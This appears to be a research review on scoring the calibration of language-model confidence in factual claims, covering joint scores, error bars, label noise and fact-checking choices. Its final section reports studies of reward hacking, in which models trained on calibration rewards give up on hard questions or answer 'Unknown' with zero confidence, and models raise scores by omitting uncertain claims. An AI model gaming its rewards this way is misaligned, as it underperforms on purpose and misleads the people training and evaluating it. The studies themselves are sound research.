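Weather services do not always check the links between forecast quantities either. Leutbecher, Baran and Ben Bouallègue, in *Evaluating multivariate ensemble forecasts*, note that developers tend to rely on scores for single quantities, and ask whether this leaves some errors undetected. They propose a histogram for two quantities at a time. For two claims, the equivalent is a table showing how often both are true, only one is true, or neither is. In the opening example, the forecast chance that two given claims are both false is 1 percent if errors are independent and 10 percent if they are linked.

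### Scores for linked claims

Histograms diagnose one forecast, but a comparison of several forecasts needs a score. The energy score is

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between them. Lower is better. The distance between two rows of yes and no is the square root of the number of claims on which they differ. When the ten claims are fully linked, the expected score is 0.28 for the linked forecast and 0.40 for the independent one.

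The energy score is strictly proper, so the correct joint forecast always has the best expected score. However, *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) reports that many practitioners avoid it because a 2013 study by Pinson and Tastu found that it barely responded to wrong correlations. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), which compared scores on financial data, also found that the energy score was generally worse than other scores at separating good models from bad ones.

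Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill introduced the variogram score in 2015 to respond more strongly to correlations. It compares the quantities in pairs:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the weights wᵢⱼ are usually 1. The financial comparison found that p = 0.5 worked best in most settings, but the choice makes no difference for yes-or-no claims, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. For such claims, each term is simply a Brier score for the event that exactly one of the two claims is true.

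The probability that exactly one claim in a pair is true is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if errors are independent and 0 if they are linked. If all ten claims are false, the independent forecast receives a penalty of (0 − 0.18)² = 0.0324 for each pair, and the linked forecast receives none. The independent forecast's total penalty over the 45 pairs is 1.46 if each pair counts once, as in *Scoring rule nets* (2024), and twice that under Ziel and Berk's formula.

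The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on differences between claims, so it cannot detect an error that affects all of them equally, as Pic and colleagues note. A forecast with a 90 percent chance that all ten claims are false and a 10 percent chance that all are true would score the same as the correct linked forecast. The claim-level Brier score would detect this mistake, so the two scores should be used together.

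Fully linked errors are an extreme case. Suppose the claims in one fifth of responses are either all true or all false, and errors in the rest are independent. Every claim still has a 0.9 chance of being true, and the correlation between any two claims in the same response is 0.2. The table compares the correct joint forecast with one that assumes independence. The last column shows roughly how many responses are needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

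| Score | Correct forecast | Independent forecast | Increase | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for single claims | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0% | No number is enough |
| Energy score | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.9% | 300 |
| Variogram score, per pair | 0.123 | 0.125 | 1.1% | 300 |
| RPS for the number of errors, undivided | 0.645 | 0.661 | 2.5% | 240 |
| Brier score for "no false claim" | 0.248 | 0.260 | 4.9% | 330 |

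The energy score hardly changes, as Pinson and Tastu would expect, but it would detect the mistake about as quickly as the others. This supports Ziel and Berk, who argue that the size of a change in a score means little unless one also considers how much the score varies from case to case. The energy score did comparatively well in their simulations, which accounted for this variation. For claims that all have similar confidence, the RPS for the number of errors seems a good first choice, partly because it is the easiest to explain.

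### Getting a joint forecast from a model

All these tools need a forecast for the claims as a group, and agreement methods already produce the data for one. If we keep each sample's result for each claim instead of averaging over the samples, each sample gives one row of yes-or-no results. Here are two invented sets of five samples, checked against four claims.

| Sample | First set | Second set |
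|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes, yes | no, yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, no, yes, yes |
| 3 | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no, yes |
| 4 | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, no |
| 5 | no, no, no, no | yes, yes, yes, yes |

Every claim has an agreement of 0.8 in both sets. The share of rows with no errors serves as the forecast probability that the whole response is correct, and it is 0.8 in the first set and 0.2 in the second. The variogram score needs only the share of rows in which two claims differ. *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) estimates the same quantity for solar power by averaging over simulated days. Because each term of the variogram score is a Brier score, Ferro's correction for a small number of samples also applies.

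If a method counts an omitted claim as a no, a short sample's row will contain many noes, and the claims will seem to fail together just because the sample was short. One could leave the entries for omitted claims blank, or continue the sample by asking the model about each omitted claim. No published study has tested either remedy.

A more serious limit is that all the samples can contain the same mistake. In the opening example, if the second model confused Lindqvist with the other chemist in one sample out of ten, the rows would show the risk. But the model might always mistake certain people for someone else and never mistake others. Its samples about a misidentified person would then agree on every claim, and the forecast would assign a 100% probability of being correct to a completely false text.

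Repeated judgments by one model tend to share their errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93 after allowing for the items' true labels. This made ten ratings equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and the correlation showed no clear relation to model size. The study used classifications rather than biographies, but it shows why a joint forecast from samples still needs checking against facts. With enough fact-checked responses, one could correct the forecast by recording how many errors occurred for each pattern of samples.

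### Scoring claims jointly and singly

The closest published experiment is in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and concerns MACI, a method for deleting doubtful claims. MACI sorts the claims from highest to lowest confidence, multiplies the confidences in that order, and keeps claims as long as the product stays above a threshold. It sets the threshold using fact-checked responses and offers the same kind of guarantee as Mohri and Hashimoto's method.

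If the claims are independent and their confidences are calibrated, multiplying the confidences of the kept claims gives the probability that they are all true. With ten claims at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, MACI would keep only two, because 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9³ is 0.73. If the ten claims were always true or false together, MACI could keep them all, with a 90 percent chance that they are all true.

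Setting the threshold with real data partly makes up for this. If every response had linked errors, a target of 80 percent would lower the threshold to 0 and all ten claims would stay. But if a group includes some responses with linked errors and some with independent errors, one threshold can't suit both. The guarantee holds whether or not errors are independent, so links between them mainly affect how much text is kept.

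Noh and colleagues tested whether it helps to show the scoring models all the claims in a response at once instead of one at a time. The table gives the average share of claims kept in answers to medical questions, grouped by a rough measure of how likely each answer was to contain errors.

| Risk group | 80% target: singly | 80% target: jointly | 90% target: singly | 90% target: jointly | 95% target: singly | 95% target: jointly |
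|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The results are nearly equal, and Noh and colleagues conclude that treating claims as independent is a workable approximation. The experiment only weakly supports this. Even in the joint version, the scoring models returned one number per claim and MACI multiplied those numbers as before, so the output could not show whether two claims were likely to be true or false together. The comparison shows that seeing the other claims did not improve the individual scores, but it does not test whether the errors are independent.

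Using the product did help keep more claims. When all the methods used the same confidence scores and a 90 percent target, MACI kept 36 to 49 percent of the claims, depending on the risk group. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which relies on the false claim with the highest confidence score in each response, kept 1 to 3 percent.

### How strongly do errors go together?

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) measured most directly whether claims in a response fail together, in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They gave 16 small open models 600 prompts that each asked five factual questions about one topic. An answer was more likely to be right after a run of right answers and more likely to be wrong after a run of wrong ones, which they attribute to momentum within the response.

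Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose models answer correctly 60 percent of the time on easy topics and 20 percent on hard ones, and that no answer affects any other. A run of correct answers then makes it more likely that the topic is easy, and so that the next answer will also be correct.

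| Preceding answers | Measured accuracy of the next answer | Accuracy from topic difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| The last one was wrong | 30% | 33% |
| The last four were right | 57% | 60% |
| The last one was right | 45% | 50% |
| The last three were wrong | 24% | 24% |

The invented topics reproduce the measurements closely, so the data don't show that one error leads to another. SALT's edited DNA sequences do show this, but for a very different task. The evidence on whether errors become more common later in a response is also mixed. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 51 percent for the first question to 30 percent for the fifth, while *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of long responses.

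Accuracy was 45 percent after a right answer and 30 percent after a wrong one, which implies a correlation of about 0.15 between neighbouring answers.

That correlation matters for a joint forecast only if the confidence values don't already account for it. If a model gives 0.6 to claims on easy topics and 0.2 to claims on hard ones, its confidence already reflects the topic, and the remaining errors are independent. If it gives 0.4 to everything, its errors will seem linked. A PIT histogram or a variogram score detects only correlation that the forecast has missed. The cause of the correlation makes no difference to error bars.

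### Error bars for claims from the same response

A study that checks 12,500 claims from 500 responses has less evidence than one that checks 12,500 separate questions. The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of m claims with correlation ρ, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor as in the variance formula for error counts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s.

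With 25 claims per response and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. Dividing 12,500 claims by 5.8 shows that they carry about as much information as 2,150 independent ones. If 72 percent of them are true, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if the claims were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates for groups of 25 prompts.

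Longer responses add little information, so it is better to check more responses. At a correlation of 0.2, a response with 25 claims provides as much information as 4.3 independent claims, and one with 100 claims provides only as much as 4.8. Unequal lengths increase the design effect, because long responses contribute more pairs of linked claims. The formula then needs the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, instead of the average length. If half the responses have 10 claims and half have 40, this figure is 34 rather than 25, and the design effect rises from 5.8 to 7.6.

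The correlation must also be measured on the quantity being averaged, which is the true-or-false labels for the share of true claims and the squared errors for the Brier score. These correlations may differ. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that one dataset can have several effective sample sizes. In a collection of news documents, the same 1,000 or so sentences were as informative as about 217 independent ones for estimating the median score, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. This matters when pooling claims to choose a confidence threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto's method avoids the problem by taking only one value from each response.

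The formula can also be quite inaccurate. Noonan examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions. The formula gave an effective size of 812, while repeatedly drawing whole questions at random gave about 1,300. One likely reason is that the formula assumes group size and score are unrelated, but questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores.

Repeated drawing, known as the bootstrap, is therefore the safer method for claims. An evaluator draws 500 responses at random from the 500 available, allowing repeats and keeping each response's claims together, and then recomputes the score. The evaluator repeats both steps a few thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the scores. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a two-stage version that draws groups first and then cases within each group.

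If a study includes several responses to each prompt, the analysis should group them by prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts to see which people the models mentioned. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses provided only as much information as 407 independent responses.

When two models are compared on the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, so much of the variation between prompts cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Multiplying the variance by the design effect would then make the error bars on the difference too wide. The bootstrap also accounts for this cancellation if it resamples each prompt together with both models' responses and recomputes the difference each time.

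## What counts as an error when text must be split, matched and fact-checked?

Every score in the previous sections starts from a list of claims marked true or false. A rain gauge supplies the outcomes for a weather forecast, but for a paragraph someone has to split the text into claims, look for evidence and decide what the evidence shows. Different choices at these steps can change the text's measured accuracy and make the same confidence values look better or worse calibrated.

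### One sentence, three lists

Suppose a model writes that Marta Lindqvist earned her doctorate in chemistry at Uppsala in 1939. The year should be 1938, and the rest is right.

| Way of splitting | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | The sentence as written | 0 of 1 |
| Separate details | She took a doctorate; it was in chemistry; it was from Uppsala; she took it in 1939 | 3 of 4 |
| Date repeated | She took a doctorate in 1939; she took one in chemistry in 1939; she took one at Uppsala in 1939; she took one in chemistry at Uppsala in 1939 | 0 of 4 |

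The last list counts one wrong date four times.

Suppose the model writes many such sentences, always gets the other details right, and gets the year right 60 percent of the time. If it gives every claim a confidence of 0.9, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 with separate details, because 90 percent of those claims are true. With either of the other lists, only 60 percent are true and the ECE is 0.30. A better model would give 0.6 to any claim that mentions the year and 1 to the rest. It would be calibrated however the sentences were split, but its Brier score would be 0.06 with separate details and 0.24 otherwise. Its skill relative to the base rate would be 33 percent with separate details and 0 otherwise.

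Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several splitting methods to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The methods produced between 20 and 44 claims per biography on average, and the share of claims that Wikipedia supported ranged from 24 to 35 percent. The lowest share came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which produced claims the text never made, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without that method the range was only 33 to 35 percent, and the methods with the fewest and the most claims both scored 33.0 percent. In this test, inventing claims lowered the score more than splitting finely did. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence does not support. Doing so raised the scores by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

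Claims can also overlap. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, give the example of a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins that yields four nested claims: he was a pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and he was that in 1969. If only the year were wrong, three of the four would still be true, for a score of 75 percent. Their method keeps the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. A claim counts as more informative the less probable it is given only bland facts, such as that the subject is a person. Here the method would keep only the longest claim, which removes the repetition but gives no credit for the parts that were right, so the score would be 0.

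### What "unsupported" means

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the grading method that much later work follows. Biographies written by a model are split into short statements with one piece of information each, and annotators mark each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. The model's score is the average share of supported statements per response, excluding responses where it declined to answer. This definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a statement, that all statements matter equally, and that Wikipedia does not contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the labels, depending on which model wrote the biographies.

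Irrelevant statements count against the model. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5 percent. It would have scored about 85 percent if its irrelevant statements had been excluded.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven contained something that Wikipedia didn't mention but probably would have if it were true. Five were subjective, often copied from Wikipedia itself, and three were annotators' mistakes.

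*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tries to exclude subjective statements by extracting only claims about events or states that someone could check. It ignores "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", for example, instead of counting it as false. It then searches Google for evidence. When people judged 320 claims against the search results, they found 55 percent supported, 2.8 percent contradicted and 42 percent inconclusive. Some inconclusive claims were too general to check, and for others no page confirmed the connection between the claim's parts. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported". Of the 144 claims in this group, only nine were contradicted, and another seven had evidence both for and against them.

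This matters for calibration because confidence is a forecast of whether a claim is true, while the label records whether a search found support for it. If half of the inconclusive claims were true, 76 percent of all the claims would be true. A model that gave every claim a confidence of 0.76 would then be calibrated but would look 21 points overconfident. Reporting the inconclusive claims separately would at least show that anywhere from 55 to 97 percent of the claims could be true.

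Splitting text can make a claim impossible to check. *Think Through Uncertainty* describes claims that were split from the context needed to interpret them. This made their labels unreliable and interfered with training the model's confidence.

### Facts that are missing

The share of supported claims takes no account of what a response leaves out. Song and colleagues therefore combine it with a target number of facts, K. If a response makes n claims and S of them are supported, then

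precision P = S/n,

recall R = min(S/K, 1),

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

K is the median number of claims per response across all the models tested on that kind of prompt. Its value can determine which of two responses scores higher.

| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 if K = 20 | F1 if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Long | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

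K depends on the other models in the test, so adding a few wordy ones can change every model's score. Studies also define K differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets it to the median number of supported claims, with GPT-5 as the fact-checker. This is normally lower than the median number of all claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports S instead.

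Another weakness is that a response gets full recall for any K true claims, however trivial. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compares the response with facts drawn from source documents and gives more weight to the relevant and prominent ones. Someone still has to choose those facts, and *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) considers it practically impossible to define the exact set of facts a response should include.

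None of these measures uses confidence. An omitted claim has no stated probability, so it never appears in a reliability diagram. A model can therefore look better calibrated by omitting claims for which its stated probabilities would be too high or too low.

### How wrong labels bend a reliability diagram

Let t be the share of claims at some confidence level that are really true. If the checker passes true claims with probability s and false ones with probability f, the share it labels true is

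observed = st + f(1 − t).

The table shows what a diagram would display for a perfectly calibrated model under two different checkers. The first misjudges 10 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones (s = 0.9, f = 0.1). The second rejects 10 percent of true claims but makes no mistakes on false ones (s = 0.9, f = 0).

| Stated confidence | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
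| Observed, errors on both kinds | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Observed, errors on true claims only | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the line rotates about its midpoint, so the model seems overconfident above 0.5 and underconfident below it. In the second, the whole line drops below the diagonal. This is more likely when the checker treats missing evidence as a sign of falsehood. Most claims in a typical biography have high confidence, so either kind of error will usually look like overconfidence. Recalibrating to the labels would then do harm by replacing a correct 0.90 with 0.82 or 0.81.

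*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found errors in its automatic grading. The grader marked "Hazell" wrong because the answer key had "James Hazell". The key also listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, when the model's answer of eight was right. Correcting such errors raised accuracy by three points for one model and four for the other, and made both look considerably better calibrated.

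People can estimate s and f by rechecking a sample of the labels, then recover the true share as (observed − f)/(s − f). In the first case, an observed share of 0.82 gives 0.72/0.8 = 0.90. The correction assumes that the checker is equally reliable at every confidence level. It also assumes that each claim has one right label, which is doubtful for ambiguous claims. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) calibrated image classifiers to the majority vote of human annotators and compared the classifiers' confidence with the share of annotators who chose each label. The average gap was about 2 points for clear images and about 18 for highly ambiguous ones.

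### When the labels and the confidence share a bias

Random labelling errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5. Amit and colleagues estimate that, with equal numbers of true and false cases, mislabelling a share e of them lowers an AUROC of A by about e(2A − 1), so 10 percent errors lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.74. The better method usually still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

Checking errors are worse when they depend on the same thing as the confidence score, such as answer length. Suppose a useless method gives high confidence to short answers and low confidence to long ones, while 70 percent of both are correct. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the checker wrongly fails 30 percent of the correct long answers, about a tenth of all labels are wrong, as in the example above. Long answers then appear to be wrong more often than short ones, which raises the method's apparent AUROC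 to 0.61.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that shared biases of this kind distort AUROC and show the effect in practice. They tested eight confidence methods with four models and four sets of short-answer questions, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Some labelling methods measured word overlap with a reference answer and tended to mark long answers wrong. One confidence score, the probability of the whole text, also falls with length, so it benefited from this bias. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence method under such labels, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. Of the labelling methods, model judges also agreed best with human labels for 450 answers.

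Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend model judges, but warn that a model used both to judge answers and to estimate confidence may make the same mistakes in both roles. They did not test long text, where a different shared bias seems possible. Confidence scores based on agreement between sampled responses are low for minor details, and a checker that relies on Wikipedia will label many of the same details false because Wikipedia leaves them out too. This overlap could explain part of the good AUROC for agreement on biographies. Hand-checking a few hundred rare details would help settle the question.

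### Nine judges, about two votes

Using several judges does little to reduce labelling errors if they make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task similar to checking a claim against a source. Kohli counted the majority choice of 100 people as the correct answer, and the 1,000 items included equal numbers with low, medium and high human disagreement.

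The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes,

and even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong together on 51 items. When they agreed unanimously, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

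However, judges whose errors are more independent are not necessarily more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models counted as about 3.5 independent judges, but each was right only about 63 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. A study would get better labels from these three, but it shouldn't treat their agreement as three separate confirmations. It would still need trusted labels to estimate s and f.

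### A storm in the wrong place

Meteorologists have a similar problem matching forecasts to outcomes. If a forecast puts a storm slightly out of place, a location-by-location comparison counts a false alarm where the storm was forecast and a miss where it occurred. Pic and colleagues call this the double penalty. It favours blurry forecasts over detailed ones.

If a storm is in square 5 of a row of nine map squares, a forecast that puts it in square 4 is wrong in two squares, but a forecast of no storm is wrong in only one. A square-by-square score is therefore better for the forecast that missed the storm altogether.

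The fractions skill score (FSS), which Roberts and Lean introduced in 2008, compares neighbourhoods instead. For each square i, let Fᵢ be the share of squares in its neighbourhood where the forecast exceeds a chosen amount of rain, and let Oᵢ be the same share for the observations. In the form given by *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026),

FSS = 1 − Σ(Fᵢ − Oᵢ)² / Σ(Fᵢ² + Oᵢ²).

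With neighbourhoods of three squares, the forecast for square 4 has a share of 1/3 in each of squares 3 to 5, and the observations have a share of 1/3 in each of squares 4 to 6. The two shares differ only in squares 3 and 6, so the FSS is 1 − (2/9)/(6/9) = 0.67.

| Forecast | Squares wrong | FSS, 1 square | FSS, 3 squares | FSS, 5 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm in the right square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
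| Storm one square away | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Storm two squares away | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| No storm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) gives a common threshold for a useful forecast, (1 + o)/2, where o is the share of squares with the event. Here the threshold is 0.56. The forecast one square off reaches it at a scale of three squares, and the forecast two squares off reaches it only at five.

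*Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) finds that predicting too much rain can improve the fractions skill score (FSS). In the example, a forecast of two storms, in squares 4 and 6, has an FSS of 0.73 with neighbourhoods of three, which is higher than the score for the single near miss. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) finds that small-scale noise can also inflate the score, though apparently not in a version that uses ensemble probabilities.

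Object-based methods identify whole storms and then compare their properties. The best-known score, which Wernli and colleagues published in 2008, has separate parts for structure, amplitude and location (SAL). Structure shows whether the forecast rain areas are too large and flat or too small and peaked. Amplitude is the difference between the forecast and observed total rain, divided by the average of the two. Location measures how far apart the centres of the forecast and observed rain are, as a fraction of the largest distance on the map, and compares how widely the storms are scattered. All three are 0 for a perfect forecast. If 10 mm falls in square 5 and the forecast was 15 mm in square 4, structure is 0, amplitude is 5/12.5 = 0.4 and location is 1/8 = 0.125. A forecaster can see from these scores that the forecast storm was somewhat too strong and only slightly out of place.

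### Near misses in text

A wrong date can get the same double penalty. Suppose a reference lists ten facts about Lindqvist, and a response states nine correctly but wrongly dates her doctorate to 1939. The wrong year counts as a false claim and the correct year counts as missing, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. If the response leaves out the date, precision rises to 1 and F1 to 0.95. The grading in *Zephyrus-R1* avoids this by not also counting a contradicted fact as missing.

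Partial credit is another possible remedy. For a single event that is d squares out of place, the FSS with neighbourhoods of n squares is 1 − d/n, as long as d is no larger than n. If the same formula is applied to years with n = 3, a date one year out scores 0.67 and a date two years out scores 0.33. The response with the near miss would then have an F1 of 0.97, higher than that of the response with no date. This proposal is based on an analogy and would need testing against readers' judgments of how serious the errors are.

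Partial credit can grade accuracy, but a stated confidence can't be scored against it. A confidence of 0.7 that someone graduated in 1938 is the probability that the year is right, not a prediction of 0.7 credit. To test calibration, one could ask the model for the probability that the year is exactly right and the probability that it is right to within a year, since each is a yes-or-no event. If the model gives a probability for every year, the ranked probability score already penalizes near misses less than larger errors.

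The analogy works for dates and quantities, and perhaps for places, but many facts have no natural distance between them. PerplexityAI dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023 instead of 2020, an error of three years. It also named the baseball player Eric Hacker Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week, which changes one word but turns a minor award into a major one. Similar wording is therefore a poor measure of distance. A distance in years may not match the harm either, because an error of one year hardly matters in most accounts of a doctorate but could change who appears to have invented something first.

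Putting a true fact in the wrong place can also make a claim entirely wrong. If a model credits Lindqvist with another chemist's prize, the prize is real, but few readers would consider the claim almost right. A similar problem arises in SALT, Amit and colleagues' benchmark without label noise, where omitting one item shifts all the later ones out of position. Aligning the answer with the correct sequence before scoring consistently raised the measured accuracy. They kept the strict comparison for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as bad as a wrong number.

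Object-based scoring may transfer better because it does not need a distance for every kind of fact. A grader could treat the doctorate as one event with a subject, a university and a year, match it to the same event in a reference, and report separately whether the event is present and which details are wrong. A wrong year would then count once, however many sentences repeat it. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) similarly argues for structured targets, because a flat list of true-or-false checks cannot express order, grouping or open-ended coverage. Matching still requires judgment. If the response describes a doctorate in physics from Lund in 1951, a grader has to decide whether it got every detail of Lindqvist's doctorate wrong or invented one doctorate and omitted the real one.

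## Can a model raise its score by choosing what to say?

A language model writing a biography, unlike a weather forecaster, chooses which claims to make, so it can improve its score by making only easy ones.

Suppose a model could make twenty claims about Marta Lindqvist. Ten have a 0.99 chance of being true, the other ten have a 0.7 chance, and the model reports these probabilities as its confidence. A claim with probability p of being true, reported with confidence p, has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.01 for the first ten claims and 0.21 for the other ten. The average over all twenty is 0.11. If the model leaves out the less certain ten, the average falls to 0.01, although the model has no more information than before and the reader learns less.

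The Brier score is still proper, so for a fixed set of claims, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence in each one. This guarantee does not extend to the choice of which claims to make.

Measuring skill against the base rate removes this advantage. The skill score is 16 percent for all twenty claims and 0 for the ten easy ones, because always stating 0.99 would do just as well on those. But a model can still raise its skill score by adding obviously false claims. If it keeps the ten easy claims and adds ten absurd ones, such as that Lindqvist was a Brazilian footballer, and gives each absurd claim a confidence of 0.01, only half of its claims are true and its skill rises to 96 percent.

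### Rewarding correct answers

The problem gets worse when developers train a model on such a score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. If the reward is just the negative Brier score, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give one answer and one confidence q. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

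y − (q − y)².

If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly reports q = p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. Chandak and colleagues used the same formula for questions about news events.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. The table shows results on new questions of this type, with all the necessary paragraphs included.

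| Reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Minus squared error only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the bottom row, the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. Its Brier score is only about 10% better than the 0.235 it would get by always stating the base rate. On six other question sets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness.

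### Wrong answers on purpose

Whether a model can gain by answering "Unknown" depends on how the reward weights correctness against squared error. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then scores better by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared error, "Unknown" scores better whenever p is below about 0.65.

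Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions like those above, again with some paragraphs removed, and measured the share of questions it answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
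|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compared with training on correctness only, doubling the squared error cut accuracy by 16 percent on easy questions and 54 percent on hard ones. One would expect this if the model had learned to give up on questions it was likely to get wrong.

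Let f(q) and g(q) be the rewards for right and wrong answers given with confidence q. Under a proper rule, the best expected reward changes with p, the probability of being right, at a rate of f(p) − g(p). As confidence rises, f does not fall and g does not rise, so this difference is smallest at zero confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that, to avoid inviting this behaviour, a proper reward must give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is almost zero. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0. The doubled penalty fails it because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0.

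A reward that fails the check does not always lead to gaming. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty barely changed accuracy, but on a harder set it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic penalty and found no deliberate wrong answers on their main task, where accuracy was 59.5 percent. But in an artificial task where the model had to guess the next of five symbols from at most five examples, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time.

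### Padding and silence

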